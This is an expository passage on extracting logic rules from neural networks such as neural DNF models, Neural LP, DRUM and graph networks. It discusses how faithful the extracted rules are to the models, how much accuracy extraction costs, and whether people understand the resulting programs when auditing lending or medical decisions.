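Differentiable logic machines, designed by Zimmer and colleagues, always keep the most probable predicate in each position. Three techniques make that choice clearer during training. Random noise on the weights keeps training from settling too early, dropout switches off parts of the network at random, and gradually lowering the softmax temperature moves the highest probability closer to 1. If two candidates have weights of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but the first rises above 0.9999 at a temperature of 0.1. On family-tree and graph problems, 95 percent of training runs with all three techniques produced rules that solved every test case, compared with 58 percent without the noise. Hierarchical rule induction, a template-based system that Glanois and colleagues published in 2022, also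 uses noise and adds a penalty to steer the weights towards interpretable rules.

These methods do not guarantee a good discrete solution. Zimmer and colleagues point out that the weights with the lowest training loss may lie between the discrete options, so pushing them towards 0 or 1 can worsen the model's fit to the data.

### How much accuracy extraction costs

The disentangling experiments provide the most useful comparison. Baugh and colleagues trained neural DNF models at least five times on each of ten datasets and reported F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the system finds. The last column of the table shows how much the older thresholding method lowered F1.

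| Dataset | Network | Extracted program | Lost by thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk (artificial puzzles) | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.076 |
| Breast cancer | 0.718 | 0.765 | 0.050 |
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.316 |
| Diabetes | 0.882 | 0.861 | 0.031 |
| Car evaluation | 0.963 | 0.935 | 0.122 |
| Forest cover | 0.859 | 0.823 | 0.036 |
| Genes, flower development | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.085 |
| Genes, budding yeast | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.159 |
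| Genes, fission yeast | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.141 |
| Genes, mammalian cells | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.045 |

Thresholding turned a perfect network for classifying mushrooms into a program with an F1 of about 0.68. The final programs scored at most 0.036 below their networks. On breast cancer, the program did better than the network, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

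These figures do not measure faithfulness. A network and a program that are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no cases can disagree on up to 20 percent of them if they make their mistakes on different cases. F1 also combines both kinds of error into one score, so an auditor needs separate counts of poisonous mushrooms classified as edible and edible mushrooms classified as poisonous.

Extraction also causes losses when the output is a choice between several options. In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh and colleagues trained models to choose actions in games and simulated tasks. At blackjack, the network won 42.2 percent of its games and the extracted policy won 40.8 percent. The share of situations in which the preferred move differed from a reference strategy rose more, from 20 to 28 percent. (The logic program was too slow to test directly, so the figures for the extracted policy come from the thresholded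 network, whose probabilities match the program's to three decimal places.) In a task with a corridor and several doors, 26 of 32 training runs produced a model that could reach the end. Extraction worked for 25 of these, and all 25 programs finished in the fewest possible steps. In the remaining case, thresholding gave equal weight to conditions that the network had weighted very differently, and the result output two actions at once.

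The same weakness grows with the number of options. In *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo trained networks to identify bird species from attributes such as bill shape. The networks classified the test birds perfectly, even with all 200 species. With 25 or more species, however, the extracted rules performed worse than the networks, mainly because thresholding could no longer ensure that the rules selected exactly one species.

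Comparing a network with the rules extracted from it can miss performance lost before extraction. The same researchers also trained models to label space shuttle reports with up to 22 kinds of anomaly. The extracted rules did about as well as the network, but the network did poorly. Its F1 was around 0.45 until training forced its units to behave more strictly like "and" and "or", after which it fell and never recovered. An ordinary neural network reached 0.545. Zimmer and colleagues found a similar drop when they trained models to find the shortest path through a graph. A version that wasn't pushed towards readable rules solved every test with 10 points and every test with 50, while the best version that produced rules solved 72.8 and 24.4 percent. An auditor should therefore compare the program with the best available alternative as well as with the network it came from.

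### Three choices for deployment

**The operator can run the trained model and show the rules as an explanation.** This keeps the model's accuracy and its continuous scores, which a lender might use to rank applicants or set interest rates. But somebody then has to show that the rules match the model, a problem the Oxford group's proofs address for Neural LP and DRUM. As the 90 percent example shows, the model and the rules can both be accurate without matching. This choice is hardest to defend when the weights don't clearly select one rule, as with the refused renter.

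**Running the extracted program and discarding the weights** removes the problem of faithfulness, because the program itself makes the decisions and no longer has to match a separate model. Rules that the threshold dropped have no effect on those decisions. The program may be less accurate, but the operator can measure the loss on cases not used for training or for choosing the threshold. On the diabetes data, F1 falls from 0.882 to 0.861. Doctors can debate whether a readable program is worth that loss, whereas they could do little with an unknown number of misleading explanations.

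Operators could also choose other interpretable models over the program. On the diabetes data, logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, scored 0.873, and on breast cancer it scored 0.796 against the program's 0.765. A decision tree scored 0.871 on diabetes, but it had more than 31,000 branches, while the extracted program had about 28 rules, averaging two conditions each. The program's short rules are therefore a stronger reason to choose it than its accuracy. Operators who choose it also lose the continuous scores, unless the program attaches probabilities to its conclusions, as the blackjack policies do.

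If the network and its extracted program disagree, an operator can strengthen the entropy penalty, repeat training from other random starting weights, or split entangled units into separate rules until the two agree. In the bird and shuttle experiments, Baugh and colleagues pruned the network and then retrained the remaining weights to recover some accuracy. For neural DNF models, the network and its program provably give the same answer for every combination of true and false inputs once every weight is −6, 0 or 6.

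That equivalence also makes it possible to repair a network by editing its rules. When Baugh and colleagues changed the goal of the corridor task, they edited the rules by hand and converted them back into a network, which completed the new task in the fewest possible steps without retraining. A standard network failed until it was retrained. For an operator who finds a faulty rule, such an edit is more predictable than another round of training. The equivalence is also a practical reason to keep a network, since the rounded network makes the same decisions as the logic program and runs much faster. Deploying the rounded network is in effect the second choice with faster software. However, agreement between the network and the rules can come from making the model worse, as in the shuttle experiment, so accuracy needs checking again after each repair.

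When a bank already has its facts in a table, the second choice is the best default, as long as the program is accurate enough. It helps much less when a neural network still supplies the facts. In the corridor task, a neural encoder first turned the grid in front of the agent into true-or-false facts, and the rules chose an action from those. Discarding the rule weights left the encoder in place, and its facts still needed a separate explanation. By contrast, the breast cancer and diabetes programs used learned cut-offs on measurements, which a doctor can check against a patient's record.

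## Measuring how much of the model the rules explain

An operator that lets the trained model make decisions has to know how many of them are explained by the rules extracted from it. The best evidence comes from Neural LP and DRUM, which learn rules whose conditions form a path of relations. Researchers at Oxford have proved what rules extracted from these models can and cannot capture. They also found that, on most of their test data, the rules missed more than nine in ten of the models' predictions.

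### How the two systems score a fact

Because Neural LP represents relations as matrices of zeros and ones, multiplying the matrix for "contact" by itself gives the number of two-step paths of contact between any two people. The model gives every possible path rule a weight, and its score for a fact about a and d is

$$\text{score}(a,d) = \sum_r w_r\, n_r(a,d)$$

Here r runs over all path rules up to a maximum length, called the depth. Rule r has weight $w_r$, and $n_r(a,d)$ is the number of different paths from a to d that satisfy the rule's body.

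Yang and colleagues describe a fact's score as the sum of the confidences of the rules that imply it, which suggests that each rule counts once. But their matrix formula counts a rule once for every path that matches it, so an auditor who relies on the verbal description will misjudge the model whenever more than one path matches a rule.

The model calculates a rule's weight by multiplying the weights along its path, rather than storing a separate weight for each rule. For each step, it stores attention weights that determine how strongly the step uses each relation, and further weights that determine which earlier results the step builds on. With 200 relations and three steps, 600 relation weights cover 8 million possible three-condition bodies. The attention weights at each step add up to 1, so the weights of all the rules for a predicate also add up to 1. Yang and colleagues deliberately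 keep the intermediate values when the model makes predictions, because they want confidences in many rules rather than an approximation of a single one.

DRUM runs several such computations in parallel sub-models and adds up their results. It can also follow a relation backwards, and it fills the unused steps of a short rule with an "identity" relation that links each thing to itself. Sadeghian and colleagues classify both systems as "fully-interpretable" because they predict only from rules, whereas competing systems also use learned numerical descriptions of each person or thing. However, each prediction uses all the rules at once, and a reader sees only the ones that pass the extraction threshold.

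Yang and colleagues tested Neural LP on ranking candidate answers, which doesn't require a boundary between accepted and rejected facts. An audit does require one, so Tena Cucala and colleagues use two thresholds. The model predicts a fact if its score exceeds the decision threshold, and the software prints a rule if its weight exceeds the extraction threshold.

### What the thresholds can guarantee

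Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that the printed program is sound, meaning that the model also predicts every fact the program derives, if the extraction threshold is at least as high as the decision threshold. Every printed rule then has a weight above the decision threshold, so a single match is enough to put a fact's score above that threshold. Other rules can only add to the score, because no weight is negative.

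This guarantee no longer holds with a lower extraction threshold. In their counterexample, the decision threshold is 0.5 and the model has one rule, with a weight of exactly 0.5. An extraction threshold of 0.4 would include that rule in the extracted program. A single match scores 0.5, which does not exceed the decision threshold, so the program derives a fact that the model rejects.

Completeness is a harder problem, and no choice of threshold solves it. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that some Neural LP models have no faithful Datalog program at all. Their example has a decision threshold of 0.75 and one rule with a weight of 0.5. With everyday names for the relations, the rule is

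```
exposed(X,Z) ← contact(X,Y), contact(Y,Z)
```

The first dataset contains contact(a,b) and contact(b,d). One path leads from a to d, so exposed(a,d) scores 0.5 and the model does not predict it. The second dataset adds contact(a,c) and contact(c,d). This creates a second path, which raises the score to 1.0, so the model predicts exposed(a,d).

If some Datalog program agreed with the model on every dataset, it would have to derive exposed(a,d) from the second dataset. Replacing c with b throughout that dataset merges the two paths into one, which gives the first dataset. Ordinary Datalog cannot require two variables to stand for different people, and the proof chooses a c that the program never mentions by name, so any derivation that used c also works with b. The program must therefore derive exposed(a,d) from the first dataset too, where the model predicts nothing. So no ordinary Datalog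 program, however long, can match the model. Wang and colleagues prove the corresponding results for DRUM.

Counting is not the only reason why printed rules miss predictions. Suppose the decision threshold is again 0.75 and the model has two one-condition rules, each with a weight of 0.4:

```
linked(X,Y) ← employs(X,Y)
linked(X,Y) ← owns_shares_in(X,Y)
```

A pair that satisfies both rules scores 0.8, so the model predicts the link, but the software prints neither. Datalog could express this decision as one rule with both conditions, but the extraction procedure prints only single paths.

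A third cause is that the extraction procedure compares each version of a rule with the threshold separately. A Neural LP model with a depth of three can represent a one-condition rule in three ways, depending on which step applies the condition. If each version has a weight of 0.3, every match adds 0.9 to the score, but the rule is not printed because each weight is below the threshold. Adding the weights before the comparison would print the rule, and the program would still be sound. An auditor can reasonably ask for this, since it requires no change to the model.

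### How much the printed rules cover

Coverage is the share of the model's predictions on a dataset that the printed program also derives. Tena Cucala and colleagues measured it for Neural LP on twelve benchmark datasets, four from each of three collections. FB15K-237 holds general facts about people, films and places, NELL-995 holds facts that software gathered from web pages, and WN18RR holds relations between word meanings. For each dataset, the model receives an incomplete set of facts and has to predict the missing ones. The test sets range from 933 to 13,763 facts.

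The researchers tested models with a depth of three at nine decision thresholds between 0.001 and 0.5. Each time, they set the extraction threshold equal to the decision threshold, which gives the largest program that their theorem guarantees to be sound. On the FB15K-237 and NELL-995 datasets, the program often derived less than 3 percent of the facts that the model predicted. On WN18RR, it typically derived between 5 and 30 percent. The share was generally higher at low thresholds, and at 0.5 it was 0.0 percent on all twelve datasets.

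The arithmetic of the weights explains much of this. Because the weights for a predicate add up to 1, at most one rule per predicate can exceed a threshold of 0.5, and at most nine can exceed 0.1. Long rules are especially likely to fall below the threshold. In a model with a depth of three, the weight of a three-condition rule is a product of seven numbers, so if each is 0.5, the weight is about 0.008. A threshold of 0.01 would leave that rule out of the printed rules, but the model would still use it, and can predict a fact because many low-weight paths support it.

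Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on DRUM, with a depth of two, three sub-models and thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.1. Coverage never exceeded 6.25 percent, and it was zero in five of the 48 combinations of dataset and threshold. Because the two tests used different depths and thresholds, their figures don't show which system is easier to explain. If a lender's program had a coverage of 6 percent, it would supply a reason for only 60 of every 1,000 refusals.

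These figures include the model's wrong predictions, and a low decision threshold produces many of them. The printed rules might cover correct predictions better or worse than wrong ones, but neither paper reports the two separately. For a high-stakes system, the more useful figure would be the share of harmful decisions, such as refusals or missed diagnoses, that the rules cover.

The benchmarks also differ from a typical table of loan applicants. Counting matters when several paths can connect the same two things, as with contacts between patients, payments between accounts or people who share an address. A rule that only uses properties of one applicant, such as high_debt(X), matches either once or not at all. Coverage could be much higher for such rules, although the model may still add up several weak ones. A lender can measure coverage without a theorem by running the model and the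 program on the same records and comparing their outputs.

Better extraction methods may help, but the evidence so far is modest. *GLIDR* (2025), which presents a system that learns rules with a more general shape than a path, also attributes the difficulty of extracting rules that reflect Neural LP and DRUM to path counting. Its own extraction method can keep several likely relations as alternatives in one condition, and no single version of the method worked best for every rule. One extracted rule for "niece" mixed two clear ideas, an uncle's niece and an aunt's niece, and the mixture is hard to check against what people know about families.

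### Restricting the model

Tena Cucala and colleagues change the model so that its rules can explain it. Their variant, max-Neural-LP, scores a fact by the largest weight of any matching rule, instead of summing over all matching paths. In the contact example, two paths score 0.5, the same as one. The model can no longer count paths or combine weak rules. If both thresholds are equal, the printed program is provably faithful, because a fact passes the decision threshold exactly when some printed rule derives it.

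This restriction barely reduced accuracy on the benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 100, the F1 score of max-Neural-LP was never more than 0.2 points below that of Neural LP on the twelve datasets, and on one NELL-995 dataset max-Neural-LP scored 60.7 and Neural LP 12.3. Neural LP was a weak baseline on some datasets, since neither version scored above 17 on any WN18RR dataset.

Readability may have suffered instead. The decision threshold that worked best for max-Neural-LP was typically around 0.00001. Since the weights for each predicate add up to 1, that threshold guarantees only fewer than 100,000 rules per predicate. The real programs may be far smaller, but Tena Cucala and colleagues give no rule counts, so an auditor should ask for them before treating faithfulness as good news.

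Wang and colleagues tested two restricted versions of DRUM, SMDRUM and the stricter MMDRUM. Suppose one rule has a weight of 0.4 in the first sub-model and matches three times, and another has a weight of 0.3 in the second sub-model and matches once. DRUM adds the weights of all four matches and gets 1.5. SMDRUM adds only the best match from each sub-model and gets 0.7. MMDRUM takes only the best match overall and gets 0.4. The table shows their F1 scores on seven of the thirteen datasets in the experiment, including one about family relationships.

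| Dataset | MMDRUM | SMDRUM | DRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 V1 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 45.9 |
| FB15K-237 V4 | 57.1 | 56.6 | 58.7 |
| NELL-995 V1 | 31.9 | 81.4 | 85.4 |
| NELL-995 V4 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| WN18RR V2 | 61.8 | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| WN18RR V3 | 33.1 | 37.3 | 43.4 |
| Family | 93.1 | 90.1 | 89.4 |

MMDRUM scored less than two points below DRUM on each of the four FB15K-237 datasets and slightly above it on family relationships. On the four WN18RR datasets it lost between 6 and 14 points. Its worst result was on NELL-995 V1, where it found 19 percent of the missing facts, compared with 76 percent for DRUM. SMDRUM recovered most of that loss, which suggests that the ability to combine different rules mattered more on that dataset than counting did.

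The restriction also changed the kind of error. On WN18RR V2, all of DRUM's positive predictions were correct. MMDRUM found slightly more of the missing facts, but 43 percent of its positive predictions were wrong. A hospital might accept that many false positives from a screening test that is followed by a second test, but not from a system that decides on surgery.

MMDRUM has the advantage that extraction is easy and took less than ten seconds on every dataset. Its program contains only path rules, though. It cannot express a rule such as

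```
citizenOf(X,Y) ← bornIn(X,Y), livesIn(X,Y)
```

Here both conditions link X directly to Y, so they don't form a path. A lending policy has the same form if it refuses people who both owe the bank money and have defaulted with it. SMDRUM can represent such combinations, but extracting all its rules takes exponential time. With a depth of three and three sub-models, extraction had not finished after three hours on the smallest FB15K-237 dataset.

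### Richer rules for an unrestricted model

The other approach leaves DRUM as it is and uses a more expressive language for the rules. Wang and colleagues add inequalities to Datalog, so that a rule can require two variables to stand for different things. In their example, a model has learned to diagnose flu from contacts. One rule has a weight of 1, the decision threshold is 1.5, and so the model needs two matches. This rule reproduces its decisions exactly:

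```
diagnose(X,D) ← contact(X,P), contact(X,Q), P ≠ Q,
                diagnose(P,D), diagnose(Q,D)
```

X gets a diagnosis if X has had contact with at least two different people who have it. An auditor can see a weakness in this rule that would be easy to miss in a matrix of weights. The logic treats different names as different people, so a flu patient whom the hospital has registered twice by mistake would count as two contacts.

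Wang and colleagues prove that every DRUM model has a faithful program of this kind, which they call a set of multipath rules. Each rule only has to count matches up to a limit, because once a path has matched often enough to pass the decision threshold by itself, further matches make no difference. That limit can still be large. If the decision threshold is 0.1 and a two-step path has a weight of 0.004, 25 matches score exactly 0.1, so it takes 26 to pass the threshold. The full rule has 52 conditions and 325 inequalities.

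The general extraction procedure also has to try every combination of path types and match counts. With nine relations and a depth of two, there are 342 path types, because the model can follow each relation in both directions. Even if two matches of any two-step path were always enough, there would be about 10¹⁶⁰ combinations for each predicate. Wang and colleagues accept that the procedure may be difficult to run in practice.

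They therefore offer a version for one fixed dataset. It takes each fact the model predicts, collects all the paths between the two entities in it, and writes a rule that requires those paths. The resulting program derives every prediction on that dataset. Its rules are also sound on every other dataset, so each gives a sufficient reason for the model's decision. In the experiments, this took less than three minutes per dataset. The slowest was NELL-995 V1, because a few heavily connected entities produced up to 1.5 million paths.

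This is probably the most useful of the repairs for a lender that has to explain individual refusals, since it loses no accuracy and gives a reason for every refusal. But the program may not cover next month's applicants, so the lender has to run the extraction again whenever the data change. Each rule also lists every path between the two things, including those that contributed very little, whereas American credit law requires the lender to give the principal reasons. Somebody would still have to trim the list, and a trimmed rule is only safe to use if the remaining conditions are enough for the model to reach the same decision.

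Wang and colleagues concede that their rules "may be challenging to interpret, as they contain many body atoms", meaning many conditions, and they plan to look for methods that favour shorter ones. Some of the conditions are plainly unnecessary. On the family data, SMDRUM produced this rule:

```
sister(X,Y) ← sister(X,Z), sister(Z,Y),
              sister(X,W), brother(Y,W)
```

The first two conditions already make X the sister of Y in an ordinary family. Wang and colleagues suspect that rules like this result from overfitting, where the model learns accidental features of its training data. A rule can also be provably faithful to the model and still be false. According to one of the rules from MMDRUM, anyone who wins an award for a film also produced it. This rule describes the model correctly, but actors often win awards for films they did not produce.

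### What carries over to the original system

Both Oxford papers leave the original differentiable ILP system of Evans and Grefenstette for future work. The proof about two paths does not apply to that system, because it keeps only the largest product when a rule matches in several ways. A second contact therefore adds nothing to the score.

If every input fact is either true or false, a faithful Datalog program should exist for every such model. Adding facts never lowers a score, no operation counts matches, and the number of reasoning steps is fixed. A finite list of fact patterns therefore determines whether a score passes the decision threshold, and each pattern can serve as the body of a rule. But the list might be enormous, and the software prints only the high-weight rules, so the practical test is again coverage on the operator's own records.

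### Accurate networks without a single sound rule

Accuracy is poor evidence that a model follows any rule, as experiments with graph neural networks show. These networks also predict missing facts, but are not designed to learn rules. They describe each item by a list of numbers and repeatedly update the list with information from the item's neighbours. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) studied a popular type that multiplies the neighbours' numbers by weights, which may be negative, and adds up the results.

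The researchers created some of the training data by taking an existing collection of facts and adding the consequences of known, simple rules of the form "if R(X,Y), then S(X,Y)". On one dataset, where such consequences made up most of the positive examples, the networks reached 99.66 percent accuracy. Yet no Datalog rule was sound for them, not even the rules that had generated the data.

The proof relies on the negative weights. It starts with any rule and a small dataset that satisfies the rule's body, then adds neighbours through relations that lower the score. With enough new neighbours, the score falls below the decision threshold and the network no longer makes the prediction, even though the rule still applies. Every output of every network that the researchers trained in the standard way had this weakness.

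Setting all negative weights to zero during training removed the weakness. On the same dataset, the restricted networks were 99.67 percent accurate, and 98 percent of the rules that had generated the data were sound for them. But the restriction hurt performance badly when some of the true rules had exceptions, such as "if R(X,Y) and not S(Y,Z), then T(X,Y)". On one such dataset, the restriction lowered accuracy from 89.0 to 66.9 percent, and only about half of the exception-free rules were sound for the restricted networks. Many medical and lending rules have exceptions, so this problem is likely to matter in practice.

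A verdict of "no sound rule" is in one respect too severe for an audit, because the dataset that refutes a rule may need far more neighbours than any real record has. A network could agree with a rule on every realistic case and still fail the test. Morris and colleagues plan to look at more relaxed definitions of soundness. An auditor and a bank could, for instance, agree that no applicant has more than 50 linked accounts and check whether the rule holds within that limit. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) takes a similarly bounded approach in a different kind of system, where the extracted formula must match the saved network's output on every input that the researchers declare. That guarantee is narrower than soundness on all datasets, but it fits a system with a known range of inputs.

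*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) studies networks in which each node averages its neighbours' numbers instead of adding them. Such a network can learn to predict a property whenever at least half of a node's neighbours have it. First-order logic cannot express that condition, although it is much more expressive than Datalog, so some of these networks have no faithful first-order program.

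Averaging also limits which individual rules can be sound. Suppose a rule predicts flu for anyone who has had contact with a flu patient. Adding a million healthy contacts leaves the rule's condition true but brings the average close to zero. Morris and Horrocks studied networks with no negative weights and a broad class of rules whose conclusions still hold when new facts are added. They proved that any sound rule in this class reduces to simpler sound rules, which can refer only to an item's own properties and to whether it has any link of a given type, not to what is at the other end of the link.

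Some of the sound rules were absurd. On a standard dataset about universities, where the networks had an average accuracy of 91.5 percent, one rule classified everything as a publication because publications in that dataset have no incoming links. On an FB15K-237 dataset, the networks had an average of 29 sound rules with no conditions. Such rules are useful to an auditor because their soundness shows that the fault is in the network rather than in a careless summary of it.

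Morris and Horrocks also give a method that produces a sound rule for any single prediction, by describing the item's surroundings in the data. On the university dataset, these rules had 25 conditions on average. When the software first searched for a simpler sound rule that gave the same prediction, the average fell to 11.

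## Testing whether people understand the rules

Differentiable ILP can find two programs that give the same answers, one easy to follow and the other hard. In one of Evans and Grefenstette's experiments, the system saw pairs of handwritten digits and had to learn whether the left digit was smaller than the right one. An image classifier supplied the facts. image1(X) means that the left image shows the number X, and image2(X) means the same for the right image. The predicate target() has no arguments and holds when the answer is yes. This was one of the solutions:

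```
target() ← image2(X), pred1(X)
pred1(X) ← image1(Y), pred2(Y,X)
pred2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Y)
pred2(X,Y) ← pred2(Z,Y), pred2(X,Z)
```

Suppose the left image shows 2, the right image shows 4, and the classifier recognises both with certainty. The third rule gives pred2(2,3) and pred2(3,4), because 3 follows 2 and 4 follows 3. The fourth rule combines these into pred2(2,4). Since the left image shows 2, pred1(4) holds, and since the right image shows 4, target() holds. After one example like this, most readers will see that pred2 means "less than".

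The system also found this solution:

```
target() ← image2(X), pred1(X)
pred1(X) ← succ(Y,X), pred2(X,Y)
pred2(X,Y) ← succ(Y,X), image1(Y)
pred2(X,Y) ← succ(Y,X), pred2(Y,Z)
```

On the same images, the third rule gives pred2(3,2), because 3 follows 2 and the left image shows 2. The fourth rule uses this to derive pred2(4,3), and then pred2(5,4). Evans and Grefenstette describe these facts as a "ladder" that starts at the left image and keeps going up. Since pred2(4,3) is one of these facts, pred1(4) holds, and so does target().

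If the left image shows 4 and the right one 2, the ladder starts above 4 and never reaches 2, so the second program rejects the pair, as the first does. When run to completion, the two programs agree on every pair of digits from 0 to 5. (With 0 and 5, the first needs six steps of inference and the second seven, so a trained model limited to six steps would get this pair right only with the first program.) But in the second program, the meaning of pred2 depends on the left digit. For example, pred2(4,3) is true when the left digit is 3 or less and false when it is 4. The condition succ(Y,X) in the second rule is also unnecessary, but to see this a reader has to notice that both rules for pred2 already require it.

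Both programs have four rules and two helpers, so the difference is not explained by size or the number of helpers, which Evans and Grefenstette give in a footnote as the causes of poor readability. An auditor could not have told which program was harder to read by counting rules and helpers.

### What people can do with a logic program

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A weak learner improves its predictions with more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches it to people, who then perform better than if they had studied the same data on their own. Differentiable ILP meets the second criterion by design, but only an experiment can show whether it meets the third. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that systems built to do science should aim for the third.

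Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues ran the first such experiment in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). They define a program's comprehensibility as how accurately, on average, people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly.

The first experiment tested what makes a program hard to read. The participants were 78 cognitive science students with some training in logic and in Prolog, a logic programming language. Each student read four programs about a family tree. The programs defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, but each called its relation p. The conditions in the rules used the names father and mother for some students, and q1 and q2 for others. Two of the programs also used a helper relation called p1, which meant "parent". For each program, the students answered seven questions, mostly about whether p held for two given people, and also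 had to suggest a meaningful name for p.

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their average score out of 7 | Average score with a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Ancestor was the hardest. Its program is short but recursive, with the same structure as the definition of "connected". Students who misnamed it scored 3.08, while guessing on the five yes-or-no questions alone would earn 2.5 on average. Everyone saw ancestor last, so tiredness may have contributed. The result is still a concern for differentiable ILP, because learning recursive rules is one of its main attractions.

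Students who misnamed the grandfather relation still answered about five of the seven questions correctly, so a reader can get most cases right while being mistaken about what the rule means. The link between correct naming and higher scores doesn't show that finding the name helps, since better students may do better at both. Asking students to name the relation before answering the questions did not raise their scores.

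Muggleton and colleagues found no general benefit from invented predicates. An invented helper predicate shortens the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three, but it raised scores only for students who saw unfamiliar names and had to name the relation after the questions. Their scores rose by about 1.6 points, and the evidence for this gain was weak (p = 0.09). They also found that familiar names made programs easier to understand, but differentiable ILP does not provide such names for the predicates it invents.

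The second experiment tested Michie's third criterion. Metagol, the classical ILP system, learned four rules for a made-up chemistry problem with the same structure as the grandparent relation. One group of 22 students first tried to find the rules from the examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases. After seeing Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24, a gain of about 1.7 standard deviations.

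A second group of 21 students saw the rules straight away and scored 4.33, about 1.1 standard deviations above the first group's initial score of 1.76. This is probably the fairer estimate, because neither group had practised on the test. Both estimates may still be too high. Guessing would earn more than 1.76, so many students had probably given up on some questions, and part of the gain may come from a greater willingness to answer.

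The experiment shows that trained readers can apply four short, exact rules that they could not have found themselves. Those rules came from a discrete search, so they had none of the leftover conditions that gradient descent and thresholding can produce.

### When explanations do not help

Muggleton and Schmid also co-wrote *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), in which learned rules sometimes made people worse at a task. The researchers used learned programs to write explanations, in words and pictures, of a winning strategy for the Island Game.

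Whether an explanation helped depended on how complex it was compared with the task. People do better without an explanation if following it takes more mental effort than solving the problem on their own. In an audit, a long rule could therefore make a loan officer worse at judging a simple application.

A more recent trial had a less encouraging result. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test is usually the one that comes closest to halving the number of possible faults. An ILP system had learned this strategy as a program with five invented predicates. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 practised without explanations, 62 got explanations that language models had written from the program, and 42 got short explanations by experts. Everyone then solved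 15 new problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list.

The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem. In an exploratory analysis by Ai and colleagues of the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, the expert explanations raised scores on the circuit problems by 1.08 standard deviations compared with no explanation, while the language models' explanations made no difference. This result comes from one subgroup and needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

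The trial is also relevant to a popular shortcut, having a language model translate the rules into plain English. When Ai and colleagues had language models grade the explanations, the models scored the longer machine-written ones higher than the hand-written templates that had helped people in earlier trials. They also gave high scores to some explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit, a critical error that the researchers caught by hand. The models dated from around early 2025, and newer ones may write better explanations. But an operator that gives its staff a translation still has to check it against the rules and then test whether the staff understand it.

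### What ratings of rules measure

Developers of differentiable systems usually run a simpler test, in which they ask people whether the rules look right. Sadeghian and colleagues showed two computer science students ranked lists of rules about family relations from DRUM and Neural LP, without saying which system produced which list. The students marked the first rule in each list that they thought was wrong. The table shows how many rules came before the marked one when rules had at most two conditions.

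| Relation | Neural LP | DRUM |
|---|---|---|
| Father | 2 | 5 |
| Sister | 3 | 10 |
| Uncle | 6 | 6 |

Neural LP's early mistakes have a mathematical cause. For rules of the maximum length, the confidence is a product of one weight for each step, and all the rules share the same weights. Suppose there are two correct rules for "uncle", a father's brother and an aunt's husband. For the first step, the model gives "brother" a weight of 0.7 and "husband" 0.3. For the second, it gives "father of" 0.6 and "aunt of" 0.4. These are the four possible rules:

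| X is an uncle of Y if X is the | Confidence |
|---|---|
| brother of Y's father | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| brother of Y's aunt | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| husband of Y's father | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| husband of Y's aunt | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |

The second rule is wrong because an aunt's brother may be the child's own father. It ranks high because it shares "brother" with the first. The correct rule about an aunt's husband comes last.

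Barring ties, the second-ranked rule differs from the top rule at exactly one step, whatever the weights are. The top rule has the largest weight at every step. If another rule differs from it at more than one step, switching one of those steps back to the top rule's choice gives a rule that is at least as confident and still differs from the top rule. DRUM avoids this problem by using several sets of weights.

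The ratings support the claim that DRUM's rules look more sensible, but the study was very small, with two students and three relations. The students judged plausibility, meaning whether a rule agreed with what they already knew about families. They did not compare the rules with the model's predictions, so the ratings are no evidence of faithfulness. In the uncle example, "brother of Y's aunt" is wrong about families, but the model gives that rule a confidence of 0.28, so an auditor who deleted it as implausible would make the list a less faithful description of the model.

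Plausible rules can also be false. Under DRUM's highest-ranked rule for "brother", two people are brothers if one is the nephew of a man who is the other's uncle. Cousins who have an uncle in common also fit this pattern. Wei, Li and colleagues (2021) calculated that it connects 77 percent of the pairs recorded as brothers in a standard family dataset, and they suggest that such figures could help to evaluate how interpretable a system's rules are. But an auditor would need to know what share of all the pairs that fit the pattern are brothers, which the 77 percent doesn't measure.

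Most people can spot a bad rule for who counts as an uncle, but few know enough about pump failures or drug interactions to judge rules about them. Ratings in those fields therefore depend much more on who does the rating.

### Length, format and confidence

Shorter rules are easier to apply, but people do not always find them more convincing. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models* (2020), collected about 3,000 judgements of learned rules from online workers. They found no strong preference for short rules and, in some domains, a weak preference for longer ones. An extra condition can make a rule sound more careful even if it does not improve the rule. If lenders choose between programs by asking staff which one they trust, they may therefore pick the one that is harder to check.

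The format of the rules also affects how well people understand them. In the older studies that Muggleton and colleagues review, people were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with trees or lists of rules. Another study compared decision lists, where a rule applies only if all earlier ones have failed, with sets of independent rules. People who read the independent rules described the categories three times as accurately. An extracted program without helpers or recursion is a set of independent rules, so this result favours it. If it has helpers, the reader has to keep several definitions in mind at once.

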